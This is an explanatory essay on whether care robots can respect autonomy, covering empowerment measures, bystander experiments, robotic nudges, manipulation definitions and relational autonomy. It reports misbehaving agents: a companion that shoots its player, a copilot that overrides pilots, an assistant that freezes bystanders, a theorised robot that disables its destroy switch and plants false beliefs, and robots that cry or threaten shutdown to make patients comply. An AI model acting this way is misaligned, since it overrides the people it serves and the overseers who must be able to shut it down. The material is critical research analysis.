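Hooker's joint autonomy principle cannot rank two permitted routes through a care home by how much they get in people's way. Ranking them requires a measure of how much each person can still do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, suggest empowerment, which is how much a person's possible actions can influence what she later perceives.

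Empowerment appeals to engineers because a robot can calculate it from a model of which actions lead to which results. Asimov's First Law, by contrast, requires the robot to understand the word "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. Alexander Klyubin, Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 as a general motive for artificial agents. They reasoned that staying healthy, saving money and becoming the leader of a gang all give an organism more control over its surroundings. Salge and Polani have the robot maximise somebody else's empowerment as well as its own. They do not offer this as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they expect the robot to have a separate main job.

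### Counting what a person can bring about

Suppose a person is in situation *r*. Let *A* be the action she takes and *S* what she perceives afterwards. Her empowerment is the capacity of the channel from *A* to *S*:

Empowerment(*r*) = max I(*A*; *S* | *r*)

The maximum is over every way she could distribute her choices among her actions. I is mutual information, which is a difference between two entropies:

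I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. H(*S*) is an observer's uncertainty about what the person will perceive, before he knows her action. H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once he knows it. The difference measures how much of what she will perceive depends on her action. Engineers normally calculate the capacity of a channel such as a telephone line, but here the channel is the world. For a longer time horizon, *A* becomes a sequence of actions and *S* becomes what she perceives at the end of it.

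If every action has one certain result, H(*S* | *A*) is 0, and her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results she can tell apart. Suppose she can stay where she is or take one step in any of four directions.

| Situation | Results she can tell apart | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is in her way | 5 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |
| A robot stands on her left and has parked a trolley on her right | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
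| She is strapped to a chair | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

In the second row, she can still try to step left or right, but both attempts leave her where she was, just as staying put does. The robot has reduced her empowerment by about 0.74 bits.

Unpredictable results also lower empowerment. If the floor were so slippery that she was equally likely to end up on any of the five squares whatever she did, her empowerment would be 0. Salge and Polani cite some psychological evidence that fits this. Martin Seligman argued in 1975 that people suffer mentally when their actions seem to have random results or none, and a 2013 study of a control task indicated that people associate low empowerment with frustration.

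The definition concerns what a person could do, whether or not she does it. An agent that maximises its own empowerment may stand where it could jump off a cliff, but it will not jump, because that would leave it with few options. Empowerment therefore measures a person's range of options, the element of autonomy that Raz's man in the pit lacked. It does not measure whether her values are her own or how well she reasons.

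### Protecting, obeying and surviving

Salge and Polani apply the same calculation to three pairs of actions and perceptions, and match each roughly to one of Asimov's laws.

| Measure | Whose actions | Whose perceptions | What maximising it makes the robot do | Nearest law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | Keep out of her way, remove obstacles and dangers | First: do no harm |
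| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Stay where she can affect it, and react to her predictably | Second: obey |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Avoid getting stuck, damaged or switched off | Third: protect itself |

In one demonstration of human empowerment, a laser beam bars a person's way in a simulated room. The robot can stand in the beam unharmed, which lets the person walk past. When she is close to the beam, her empowerment is highest if the robot stands against the wall and blocks the laser, so a robot that maximises her empowerment will go there. Nobody programmed a rule about lasers or told the robot that she wanted to cross. Her empowerment is low if the robot stands right next to her, because it takes up space she could move into. If the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference.

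Transfer empowerment measures how much influence the woman has over her robot. Suppose she gives it yes-or-no instructions. If it always carries them out, she has 1 bit of influence. If it gets 11% of them wrong, she has about half a bit, and if it responds at random, she has none. But she also has a full bit if the robot always does the opposite of what she says, because her words still determine what it does. Salge and Polani accept that only consistency matters, and expect people to learn which gestures produce which reactions. That is reasonable for gestures, which have no fixed meaning. But "no" already has a meaning, and the woman should not have to ask for a tablet to avoid being given one.

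Most testing of the measures has used a computer game by Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in which the measures control a companion who follows the player through a dungeon. The companion avoided blocking the player's path and shot enemies who were about to kill the player. When enemies threatened both of them, it saved itself first and let the player take a minor injury. Salge and Polani argue that this may be in the player's interest, since a living companion is worth more to the player than the lost life point.

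Salge explains in Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* that the companion occasionally shot the player for no reason. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine and still do everything he could do before, so shooting him made no difference over the few moves that the companion looked ahead. The team solved this by making injuries reduce a player's abilities. In a care home, the equivalent would be a robot that grips a resident's arm too hard while helping her up. The grip hurts her but doesn't limit where she can go afterwards, so a robot guided by empowerment would still need a separate rule against causing pain.

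Salge also told Quanta Magazine that his group had not yet put the method on a real robot because calculating channel capacity far into the future takes too much computing in a setting as rich as the real world.

### The refused tablet in bits

Human empowerment counts against forcing the tablet on the woman, although the Kantian test in HERA permitted it. She can normally bring about two results, swallowing the tablet or not, and this choice is worth 1 bit. If the robot makes her swallow it whatever she does, both actions have the same result and she loses the bit. She also loses other options while the robot holds her wrists.

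Hiding the tablet in her soup is different, because empowerment depends on what she perceives. If she refuses, she sees the robot take the tablet away, and if she accepts, she feels herself swallow it. She can tell the two apart, so she keeps the full bit of empowerment even though she gets the medicine either way. The robot would detect a loss only if it looked far enough ahead to include her drowsiness later in the day. Later researchers mostly measure effects on the state of the world instead of on perceptions. Their methods could count hiding the tablet as a loss, provided someone had included the tablet's location in the robot's model.

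The time horizon also matters for confinement. With a horizon of three steps, locking the front door does not lower the woman's empowerment while she is in bed, just as the robot's position made no difference when it was far from the laser. This would matter little if the robot always unlocked the door as she approached, but a great deal if it had lent her wheelchair to a neighbour.

Lengthening the horizon solves these problems but again gives the robot a reason to use force. Suppose a stroke would reduce the woman's empowerment by 1 bit at every moment for ten years. If the robot adds up her empowerment once a minute, the total loss is about 5.3 million bits, whereas forcing the tablet on her reduces her empowerment by 1 bit for one minute. A robot that maximised the total would therefore use force if the tablet reduced her risk of a stroke by more than about one in five million. This is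 the argument for hard paternalism, that overruling someone now protects her self-government later, with a very low threshold for using force.

Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot with a long enough horizon would need only human empowerment, since it would learn that people benefit from robots that survive and respond to them. The tablet example is a counterexample for obedience, because a robot that looks ten years ahead has a reason to ignore any refusal that slightly increases the chance of a lasting disability.

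### Helping without knowing the goal

The usual way to build a helpful robot is goal inference, in which the robot watches what a person does, estimates her goal, and helps her achieve it. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared this with empowerment on a small grid, where a simulated person was surrounded by heavy blocks that the robot could move. Goal inference always worked when the robot had only two candidate goals and one of them was right. The person reached her goal in only 55% of trials when it was missing from the list, and in 50% when every square was a candidate. The robot sometimes put a block on the square she was trying to reach. She then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further clue about her goal.

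The robot that maximised her empowerment succeeded in every trial, though she needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 under goal inference at its best. It did not try to infer her goal, so it could not infer the wrong one. This seems an advantage for autonomy, because clearing a path leaves the decision to her, whereas acting on a wrong guess about what she wants partly replaces her decision with the robot's.

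Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people, who played a game of landing a spacecraft with help from a software copilot. The copilot could not see the landing site. In one version, its training included a bonus for keeping the craft where it could still reach many different positions. Calculating true empowerment would have taken too long, so the researchers simulated ten random flights from each point and measured how widely the end positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot trained with the bonus and 17% with the one trained without it.

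Players also rated their control over the craft higher, at 4.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they asked. The study is therefore good evidence that the bonus helped people succeed, but weak evidence that it made them feel more in control. Some players noticed that the craft flew more steadily but gave them less control over the left and right thrusters.

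The size of the bonus mattered a lot. When it was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, even though the goal of the game was to land. Landing counted as a loss because a craft on the ground has far fewer places it can go than one in the air.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, found the same problem with a simpler measure, the number of places another agent can reach. In one grid, a helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open so that the other agent could reach an apple. In another, the apple was at the closed end of a corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the corridor offered few places to go. It kept out of the way when it looked further ahead and gave the future more weight.

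In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) made the approach work from images. They trained neural networks to estimate how much a person's current action changes the states she is likely to reach later, and rewarded the assistant for increasing that effect. They tested it in a cooking game where the assistant passes ingredients to a computer-controlled cook. On the most cramped layout, their assistant scored about 91 points, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for the method of Du and colleagues.

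The closest evidence from a physical machine comes from a wheelchair study that does not use empowerment. *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction* (Kille, 2026) compares two kinds of assistance for people pushing an intelligent powered wheelchair. One smoothed out the natural variation in their movements and the other preserved it. People performed about equally well with both but felt significantly more agency when the chair preserved the variation. A measure that counted only destinations would rate both kinds of assistance the same if they let people reach the same places, but people apparently also care about how much they control the steering.

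### What a count of options leaves out

Empowerment counts a person's options without weighting them by their value. Suppose the woman can go into the kitchen, the bathroom, the bedroom or the street, which gives her log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the robot locks the front door but unlocks three empty cupboards, she has six options, and her empowerment rises to about 2.58 bits even though she can no longer reach the street.

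Myers and colleagues prove that raising a person's empowerment guarantees her a certain average success at getting what she wants, but the proof assumes that she is equally likely to want any possible state of the world. In fact, people want to go out far more often than they want to look into an empty cupboard. A designer can partly correct for this by choosing which differences between states the robot counts. Salge and Polani point out that if the robot models only a person's position, it will protect only her mobility, and if it also models what she sees, it may protect her view. But somebody then has to judge which differences matter to her, and empowerment was supposed to work without that knowledge.

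People also give up options on purpose. A woman trying to stop smoking might hand her cigarettes to the robot and tell it not to return them before Monday. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give them straight back, repeating the hovering copilot's mistake. Myers and colleagues give a more serious example. A couple who have a child can no longer travel wherever they like, yet nobody would want an assistant that stopped families from having children. Promises, marriages and careers also close off options, and making such commitments is a large part of governing one's own life.

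Effective empowerment, the version that Myers and colleagues use, has a different problem. Standard empowerment takes the maximum over everything a person might do, while effective empowerment uses her actual pattern of behaviour, because that is easier to estimate. Suppose the woman refuses her tablet every morning. Her action is completely predictable, so it carries no information, and her effective empowerment over the tablet is 0 bits. The robot could take the decision away from her without lowering the score. If she wavered and accepted half the time, the score would be 1 bit. The measure therefore gives the least protection to people who have made up their minds, such as the patient who refuses an antibiotic because of lifelong religious beliefs.

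*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to a writing and coding assistant, which fills in text that a language model can predict with high confidence so that the person can concentrate on the important design decisions. This works well for routine lines of code, which, like the tea robot's route around the cat, are choices few people care to make themselves. But a choice can be predictable because it is trivial or because the person has already settled it, and a robot in someone's home would need to distinguish the two.

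Empowerment also does not measure changes in what a person wants. If the robot talked the woman out of ever leaving the house, this manipulation would affect her authenticity, but her empowerment would stay the same because the front door would still open.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity takes no account of people's goals, of their mistakes, or of there being several of them. They start instead from a large set of goals that a person might have. For each goal *g*, they estimate the probability *C*(*g*) that she would achieve it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is then:

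Power = log₂ of the sum of *C*(*g*)² over all goals

The exponent is adjustable, and they favour 2. If the woman could certainly achieve any one of five goals, this gives log₂ 5, the same as before. If she would succeed at each only 80% of the time, it gives log₂ (5 × 0.64) ≈ 1.68 bits.

Because the measure includes human error, it rewards a robot for adapting its help to what the person can manage. A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer her as many options as possible, but Heitzig and Potham prove that theirs would stop once the list became so long that she often picked the wrong one. Their robot would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, but would eventually obey. In their example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot asks once before acting. The landing problem is also smaller, because "the craft is on the ground" is one of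 the goals and a robot that never let anyone land would make it unattainable.

The measure still gives every goal the same weight, so the empty cupboards count too. Heitzig and Potham chose equal weights because they think robots cannot reliably learn what individuals want. They mention that a designer could instead weight the goals by how likely a person is to have them.

Their analysis also shows that a robot can protect people's power without respecting their decisions. In one of their models, the robot has an off switch that pauses it and another that destroys it. In most versions, the robot leaves the pause switch working but disables the other, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. Such a robot would overrule an owner who wanted to get rid of it, in order to preserve her options. They also expect that it might sometimes give people false beliefs about one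 another, if this helped them coordinate and so achieve more. These are theoretical predictions that the researchers have not yet tested on people.

### When helping one person costs another

A robot that serves one person usually shares its surroundings with others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses empowerment to measure what happens to bystanders, the people a robot affects while serving somebody else. For instance, a nurse's robot might block a patient's way without anyone intending it.

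Their simulations take place on a grid of five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, and when one of them reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. An assistant learns to help the user in one of two ways, by inferring the user's goal or by maximising the user's empowerment. Nothing in its training refers to the bystander's interests. The bystander's loss is:

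Loss = bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment by simulating three steps ahead and recording how much the bystander's first move affects where the bystander ends up. They add this up over a run, and count the bystander as disempowered if the loss is above zero. They generate 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant.

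| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses when it maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander loses when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move around and push boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Move around, push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective makes no statistically significant difference in the first two rows but a large one in the last two, and the gap is widest when the assistant can freeze people. Yang and colleagues suggest that a wandering bystander interferes with an assistant that has inferred where the user is going, and that freezing the bystander removes the interference. In their examples, this assistant repeatedly froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The other assistant has less to gain from a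 freeze because it already allows for the wandering, calculating the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moves at random.

The baseline may also explain part of the gap. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander presumably sometimes does, which lowers the bystander's empowerment in the baseline. A trained assistant that seldom used this power would look good by comparison. So the fall from 31% to 27% is not evidence that giving a robot the power to freeze people makes the robot safer. Comparing the trained assistant with one that did nothing would have made this clearer.

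The choice of baseline also affects what counts as a wrong. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant doesn't move the box because doing so would not help the user. A random assistant sometimes moves it by accident, so the bystander has lost empowerment relative to the baseline, even though the trained assistant has only failed to help. In another layout, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Most people would judge that more severely, but the percentages in the table do not distinguish the two cases.

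The percentages also don't measure how often a robot in a real building would disempower people. The program that generated the layouts always placed the user where boxes could trap them, so that the assistant would have something to do, and a five-by-five grid is a tight space for three. The experiment does show that an assistant can take options away from bystanders without any hostile aim, and that the harm from powerful assistants depends heavily on their objective.

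An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts, weighting both people equally. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. People who buy a robot to help them may not accept that, and Yang and colleagues leave open how much the user should give up.

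Another weakness of a plain sum is that it would let the robot take all of the bystander's power if the user gained slightly more. Heitzig and Potham prevent this with a formula that gives extra weight to whoever has the least power. A designer can set it so that no gain to one person makes up for taking another person's last bit of choice. If each of two residents has 1 bit, the robot may not reduce one of them to 0 even to give the other access to the whole building. This works more like a right than a sum, but it protects only the last bit, so the robot could still take several options from a visitor who has many while helping someone else.

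Every person in the bystander experiments was a simple program that planned the shortest path to its goal and never changed its approach. When the assistant stood on the bystander's goal, the bystander kept walking up to it and getting blocked. A real visitor would tell the robot to move, but none of these assistants could take an instruction from someone it was not serving.

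## Robots that persuade and nudge

Suppose the robot doesn't restrain the woman, tamper with her soup or stop her from leaving the house. When she refuses the tablet, it might instead talk to her about strokes until she gives in, lower its head and look sad, or set the tablet beside her tea, where she will probably pick it up without thinking. She remains free to refuse each time, and her measured empowerment would not fall even if the robot changed what she wanted. If the robot wrongs her, the wrong lies in how it gets her to agree.

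### Why a robot may persuade better than a screen

A phone can remind someone to take a tablet, but Borenstein and Arkin argue in *Robotic Nudges* that a robot has more ways to influence them. It can stand close, tilt its head, cross its arms, pat them on the shoulder or move things around the room. Formosa adds that people tend to follow the same rules of politeness with machines as with each other, and that they see a robot as more of a person the more human-like and responsive it is. Refusing a robot that has just brought your tea might therefore feel rude in a way that ignoring a phone does not.

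In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025) tested an appeal of this kind on 135 people. Each person sat and played a guessing game with Misty, a desktop robot with big eyes and a childlike voice. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot. In one round, Misty guessed wrong, looked disappointed and asked for comfort. After the game, it announced a five-minute break and urged the person to get up. With 68 people, it looked slightly concerned and said, "It would make me happy if you could stand up and walk around". With the other 67, it kept a neutral face and cited research on the health benefits of active breaks.

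People who heard the appeal to the robot's feelings stayed active for longer. The researchers had planned the sample assuming a difference of about half a minute. This is decent evidence that such an appeal can motivate people more than a health reason does. But Misty's face changed along with its words, so either could have made the difference. Standing up also takes almost no effort for a healthy person of 25, the average age in the experiment, and none of the participants had already refused.

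The experiment did not compare the robot with a screen. In an earlier study by Xu and colleagues, people only watched videos of a robot, and the appeal to the relationship worked less well than the health message and provoked more resistance. The contrast fits the idea that physical presence matters. However, the video study measured people's intentions while the later one measured their behavior, and the viewers had not first played with the robot for ten minutes.

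People can also resist a robot's influence. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier experiments on compliance, including one in which people protested more about a tedious task when a robot was in charge than when a human was. Several experiments found that a more human-like appearance made no significant difference to compliance, and the results on authority are mixed.

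People may also misjudge how much a robot influences them. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a small study, participants followed 22 of a robot's 36 suggestions about how to divide resources. One participant followed all three suggestions they received, despite not finding the robot persuasive. A robot at home could experiment on its owner by trying a different face each morning until it found one that persuaded her.

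### Who controls the nudge

Setting the tablet beside the tea is a nudge, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for influencing a choice without forbidding any option or changing incentives much. Cash machines nudge customers by returning the card before the money, so that fewer people leave the card behind.

Borenstein and Arkin consider robots that nudge people to treat others better. Such a robot might smile when a child shares a toy and look disappointed when the child refuses. It might remind its owner about a charity appeal, or tap a parent who is working while a child sits alone in front of the television. Borenstein and Arkin acknowledge that such nudging goes beyond paternalism, since it mainly benefits someone other than the person nudged, and they leave open whether it is acceptable. Their main contribution is to distinguish three pathways, which differ in how much control the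 user has. The examples in the third column are Formosa's.

| Pathway | Who controls the robot's behaviour | Example | The tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt in | The user has to choose it | The robot gives advice on clothes if the user asks | She asks the robot to put the tablet beside her tea each morning |
| Opt out | It happens by default until the user stops it | The robot calls for help after a fall unless the user cancels within ten seconds | The robot puts the tablet there from the first day, until she tells it to stop |
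| No way out | The user cannot stop it | The robot regularly reports its location to the manufacturer | The robot keeps putting the tablet there whatever she says |

Opting in fits best with autonomy, because the woman decides how the robot may influence her. Opting out relies on inertia. This can help people, such as employees who would never get round to joining a pension scheme that gives them free money, but users may come to feel that the technology controls them. Borenstein and Arkin suggest that the third pathway might be justified if the good of society outweighs the user's autonomy, as with speed limiters in some cars. That argument hardly applies to the tablet, because refusing it puts nobody else at risk.

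The labels can hide who made the choice. If the woman's son bought the robot and ticked the box for reminders, she did not opt in herself. Her own consent may also not cover everything the robot does. She might agree to reminders, for example, but not to the sad faces the robot starts making months later. As Formosa points out, people tend to follow a machine's advice uncritically, so someone who formally keeps a decision may in practice leave it to the machine.

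### Prompting reflection or bypassing it

A nudge can work on deliberate thought, which Thaler and Sunstein call the Reflective System, or on quick and mostly unconscious reactions, which they call the Automatic System. Asking the woman whether she remembers what the tablet is for prompts her to think. The sad face and the tablet beside the tea work best if she doesn't think. Formosa regards nudges that prompt reflection as less worrying and advises designers to limit the other kind.

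Whether a nudge bypasses a person's thinking is a separate question from whether she controls it. A woman who knows she is forgetful can sensibly opt in to a nudge that bypasses her thinking. But designers will often have a reason to prefer such nudges even when nobody has asked for them. Borenstein and Arkin suspect that subtle cues influence people more than lectures do. If they are right, a robot that is rewarded for each tablet a patient takes will learn to use cues such as a sigh instead of explanations.

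Klincewicz (2019), in *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice*, proposes robots that nudge people towards moral reflection. He objects that Borenstein and Arkin do not show why a robot should encourage charity in particular. He also doubts their later suggestion that robots should cultivate empathy, because empathy can make people care too much about those they easily identify with. His robot would instead exercise the capacities that people use in moral thinking, whatever conclusions they reach, through practices from ancient Stoic philosophy:

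- It asks its owner how much control she has over something upsetting in the news.
- It has her imagine losing something she is fond of, such as a favourite cup. Epictetus recommended the same exercise for one's wife and child, but Klincewicz would have the robot leave such subjects alone.
- In the evening, it asks whether she has reviewed her day.
- When she dwells on the past, it suggests a more positive side of what happened.
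- When she is angry, it encourages her to think about the cause.

The evidence that robots could improve people morally is indirect, as Klincewicz says. Cognitive behavioural therapy draws on Stoic ideas and helps people with anxiety and depression, but nobody has shown that a robot's prompts would make people morally better. Klincewicz also concedes that teachers and therapists might achieve as much for less money.

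The evening review suits the woman with the tablet well, because she could look back on her refusal and decide that she was right, and the robot would still have done its job. Some of the other exercises are less neutral. A care-home resident has little control over a locked front door, so a Stoic robot might teach her to stop being angry about it when she ought to complain. Klincewicz admits that a phone could deliver the same prompts, but says that a robot can also engage people emotionally with a smile or nod. That advantage comes largely from automatic reactions, which designers should be wary of using in a robot meant to encourage reflection.

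### Hidden influence and careless influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. It contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to the other person, and with coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one. Unlike people who are coerced, who know what is happening to them, people who are manipulated don't fully understand why they acted as they did.

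Two examples show what the definition covers. In the first, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends parade martinis in front of you. They tempt you but do not manipulate you, because you can see what they are doing and take it into account. In the second, you plan to go out drinking although you agree that you shouldn't. Other friends secretly arrange for you to see articles about alcohol and weight gain, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation even though you end up doing what you thought best.

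An influence can be open even if people don't fully understand the psychology behind it. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet, for example, understand roughly why it is there. An influence is hidden when it violates assumptions people can normally rely on. The robot's sad face might do this, since people normally assume that someone who looks sad is sad. If the woman takes the tablet to cheer the robot up, she does so without knowing that a designer chose the face because it makes people comply.

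Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation can be completely open. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and tries to make her feel guilty by repeatedly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels. Even if Janice knows exactly what he is doing, it still looks like manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip either coerces her, by leaving her no real choice, or gets her to act on a bad reason.

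Klenk also argues that if manipulation has to be hidden, a devious car salesman stops being a manipulator as soon as the buyer sees through him. Susser and colleagues accept something like this, because they think "manipulate", like "deceive", applies only when the attempt succeeds. This usage is reasonable but awkward for a robot's designer, who has to judge an action before knowing whether it will work.

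On Klenk's account, manipulation is careless influence. An agent acts manipulatively if it tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether its method reveals any reasons she has to do so. He does not think this is always wrong, since parents often influence small children this way.

### Can a robot check what it is about to say?

The definitions can give different verdicts on the same behaviour.

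| What the robot does | Is it hidden influence? | Is it careless influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the risk of a stroke so that she has a relevant reason | No | No |
| Gives the same explanation only because it is the message most likely to work | No, if she can tell it is trying to persuade her | Yes |
| Looks sad because this works, and she thinks she has hurt its feelings | Yes | Yes |
| Looks sad because this works, and she knows that | No | Yes |
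| Explains the risk so that she has a reason, but conceals a side effect | Yes, if she trusts it to tell her what matters | No |

To test for hidden influence, the robot would have to predict what the woman will notice and what she takes for granted. A designer could approximate this by having the robot draft an honest explanation of its plan and estimate whether the plan would still work if she heard the explanation. "I am telling you about strokes because I think you should know" would pass easily, but "I am looking sad because you usually give in when I do" probably wouldn't. This test is somewhat stricter than Susser and colleagues require, but the robot could check its predictions about her against her later reactions.

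Klenk's test is about how the robot chose its method, which a designer may be able to inspect. Suppose the robot estimates that a sad face has a 60% chance of getting her to take the tablet and an explanation has a 40% chance. If it considers only these chances, it chooses the face. If the chances were reversed, it would choose the explanation but still be careless, because it would drop the explanation as soon as something else worked better. To pass, the robot would need a rule that allows only methods that show her a reason. This is harder to verify when a language model writes the robot's sentences, because there may be no separate score to inspect.

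The last row of the table shows a weakness in Klenk's definition, which covers whether the robot reveals reasons for taking the tablet but not whether it reveals reasons for refusing it. A designer could use both tests and also require the robot to mention important facts on the other side.

### A rule against emotional manipulation

Jason Wilson, a computer scientist at Tufts University, outlined a robot architecture with a rule against manipulation. Wilson, in *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks*, uses a scenario that he had developed with Matthias Scheutz and Gordon Briggs. A robot called SAM reminds Patty to take her medicine, which she needs on a strict schedule. Patty is distressed and does not want it. SAM has four options:

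- It can exploit her attachment to it by crying, or by threatening to shut down unless she takes the medicine.
- It can give her the medicine itself, which could amount to battery if she resists.
- It can reason with her.
- It can show concern, by echoing her worries or listening patiently while she talks.

A component called the Goal Manager selects SAM's actions and blocks any that break a constraint, which is a rule that marks certain actions as impermissible. It therefore rejects the emotional manipulation before SAM acts, however well the manipulation might work. It may then select showing concern over reasoning with her, if concern has the higher "moral expectation value".

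To calculate that value, the robot simulates the states that would follow from an action and adds up how good or bad they are. It gives extra weight to anything it uses as a means to its goal, so harming Patty to get the medicine into her counts for more than harming her as a side effect. It also adjusts for how much empathy the situation calls for. Wilson reports that the model's ratings correlated highly with people's judgements about runaway trolleys, but he had not yet tested it on medication and was still building the architecture.

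The constraint has an advantage over the Andersons' medication principle, in which a large enough harm can outweigh autonomy. An action that the constraint forbids stays forbidden however much it would benefit Patty's health. But the Goal Manager has to classify crying as manipulative, and Wilson describes no procedure for doing so. In practice a programmer would have to label the action in advance. If SAM learned a new tactic, such as going quiet for an hour after each refusal, the constraint would not stop it until somebody had labelled that too.

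The labels would also have to distinguish between similar cases. Wilson favours showing concern partly because it builds trust and rapport, which should improve later interactions. But SAM presumably feels no concern, and the experiment with Misty used a concerned face to get people moving. If SAM listens to Patty because she is upset, few people would object. If it listens because patients who feel heard take more medicine, its influence is careless by Klenk's definition, and also hidden if she doesn't realise this. SAM's outward behaviour is the same in both cases, so a label on the behaviour cannot separate them, and the constraint would have to apply to the robot's reason for choosing it.

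### There is no neutral place for the tablet

The robot cannot avoid influencing the woman, even if its designer wants it to, because it has to put the tablet somewhere. She is more likely to take it if it is beside her tea, and more likely to forget it if it is on a high shelf. Defenders of nudging make the same point about cafeterias, where some of the food has to be at eye level. Even a blank face affects how people take what the robot says. Susser and colleagues agree that nobody is free of outside influence, and follow Raz in calling an autonomous person only "part author" of her life. If every design influences people, it may seem pointless to complain about any particular one.

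That conclusion doesn't follow, because some influences leave a person much better able to govern herself than other influences do. A designer can ask whether the robot discloses what it is doing, whether the person can easily refuse, and whether she would endorse the influence later.

Disclosure has few drawbacks when the nudge is a reminder. The robot can tell the user that it put the tablet by the tea so that she would see it. But an influence can still affect people who know about it. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has no plans for children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision.

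Refusing also has to be easy in practice. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber's app responded when drivers tried to log off. It might ask whether they were sure, or tell them they were only ten dollars short of an arbitrary total. The drivers were free to leave, but the company had made leaving harder. A robot that accepts the woman's refusal but brings the tablet back every ten minutes makes refusing harder in much the same way. One clear "no" should end the persuasion for that dose, including the sad looks, unless the robot has new information to give her.

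Later endorsement is the hardest to check. In the evening, the robot should ask her whether she minds that it put the tablet where she would take it without thinking, rather than whether she is glad she took it. The drinker whose friends planted the articles might be glad he stayed sober and still resent their method. Even a sincere "no" from her would prove little if months of the robot's influence had changed the values she judges by, since her authenticity would then be in doubt.

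These conditions can distinguish two uses of the same nudge. If the woman often forgets her tablets and has asked for help, a tablet beside her tea helps her do what she has already decided to. If she has just refused the tablet, the robot is using her tea to get her to take it anyway.

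## Care robots and people who depend on help

The woman with the tablet can do most things for herself, so a robot can usually respect her refusal by taking the tablet away. A man who cannot get out of bed without help needs more from a robot, because he would stay in bed all day if it left him alone. He may still have firm views about when he gets up, who washes him and how he spends the afternoon.

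Writing about autonomy in long-term care in 1988, Bart Collopy distinguished between making decisions and carrying them out. A man confined to bed may be unable to carry out many of his decisions but still able to make them. Carers who overlook the difference may start deciding things for him because they already lift and dress him.

### Self-trust and recognition

Relational accounts of autonomy explain why it also matters how his carers treat him. Several are collected in Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's *Relational Autonomy* (2000). They share the premise that people form their identities and learn to make decisions through relationships with others. In causal versions, relationships strengthen or weaken the skills a person needs to govern herself, while in constitutive versions, a person's standing among other people is part of what autonomy is.

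Mackenzie set out her own account of autonomy in 2014. To govern her life, a person needs the competence and authentic values to make decisions, and the freedom and opportunity to act on them. She must also regard herself as entitled to decide, which takes self-respect and self-trust, and other people must recognise her as someone whose decisions count.

A person can meet Mackenzie's conditions for autonomy while depending on help. A man who needs help getting out of bed can meet them if he tells his carer that he wants to get up at ten, expects her to listen, and gets up at ten. If his carers talk to each other as if he weren't there and get him up at six, he may decide after a few months that his opinion about the time is not worth mentioning.

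One objection is that if being recognized by others is part of autonomy, a person becomes less autonomous just because people ignore him. This would be dangerous if a care robot gave less weight to the refusals of less autonomous people, because staff could then weaken his protection by being rude to him. A designer can avoid the problem by separating a person's claim to decide from his capacity to govern himself, so that the claim stays as strong even if rudeness damages the capacity.

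Suppose two robots can each lift a man onto the toilet, and both stop if he says no. One announces that it is time and starts lifting. The other asks whether he is ready and waits for an answer. The two would score the same on a measure that records only where he ends up and whether he could refuse. But the robot that asks is better on a relational account of autonomy, because several times a day it gives him a reason to think his answer matters.

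### The KOMPAÏ robot and the company it may replace

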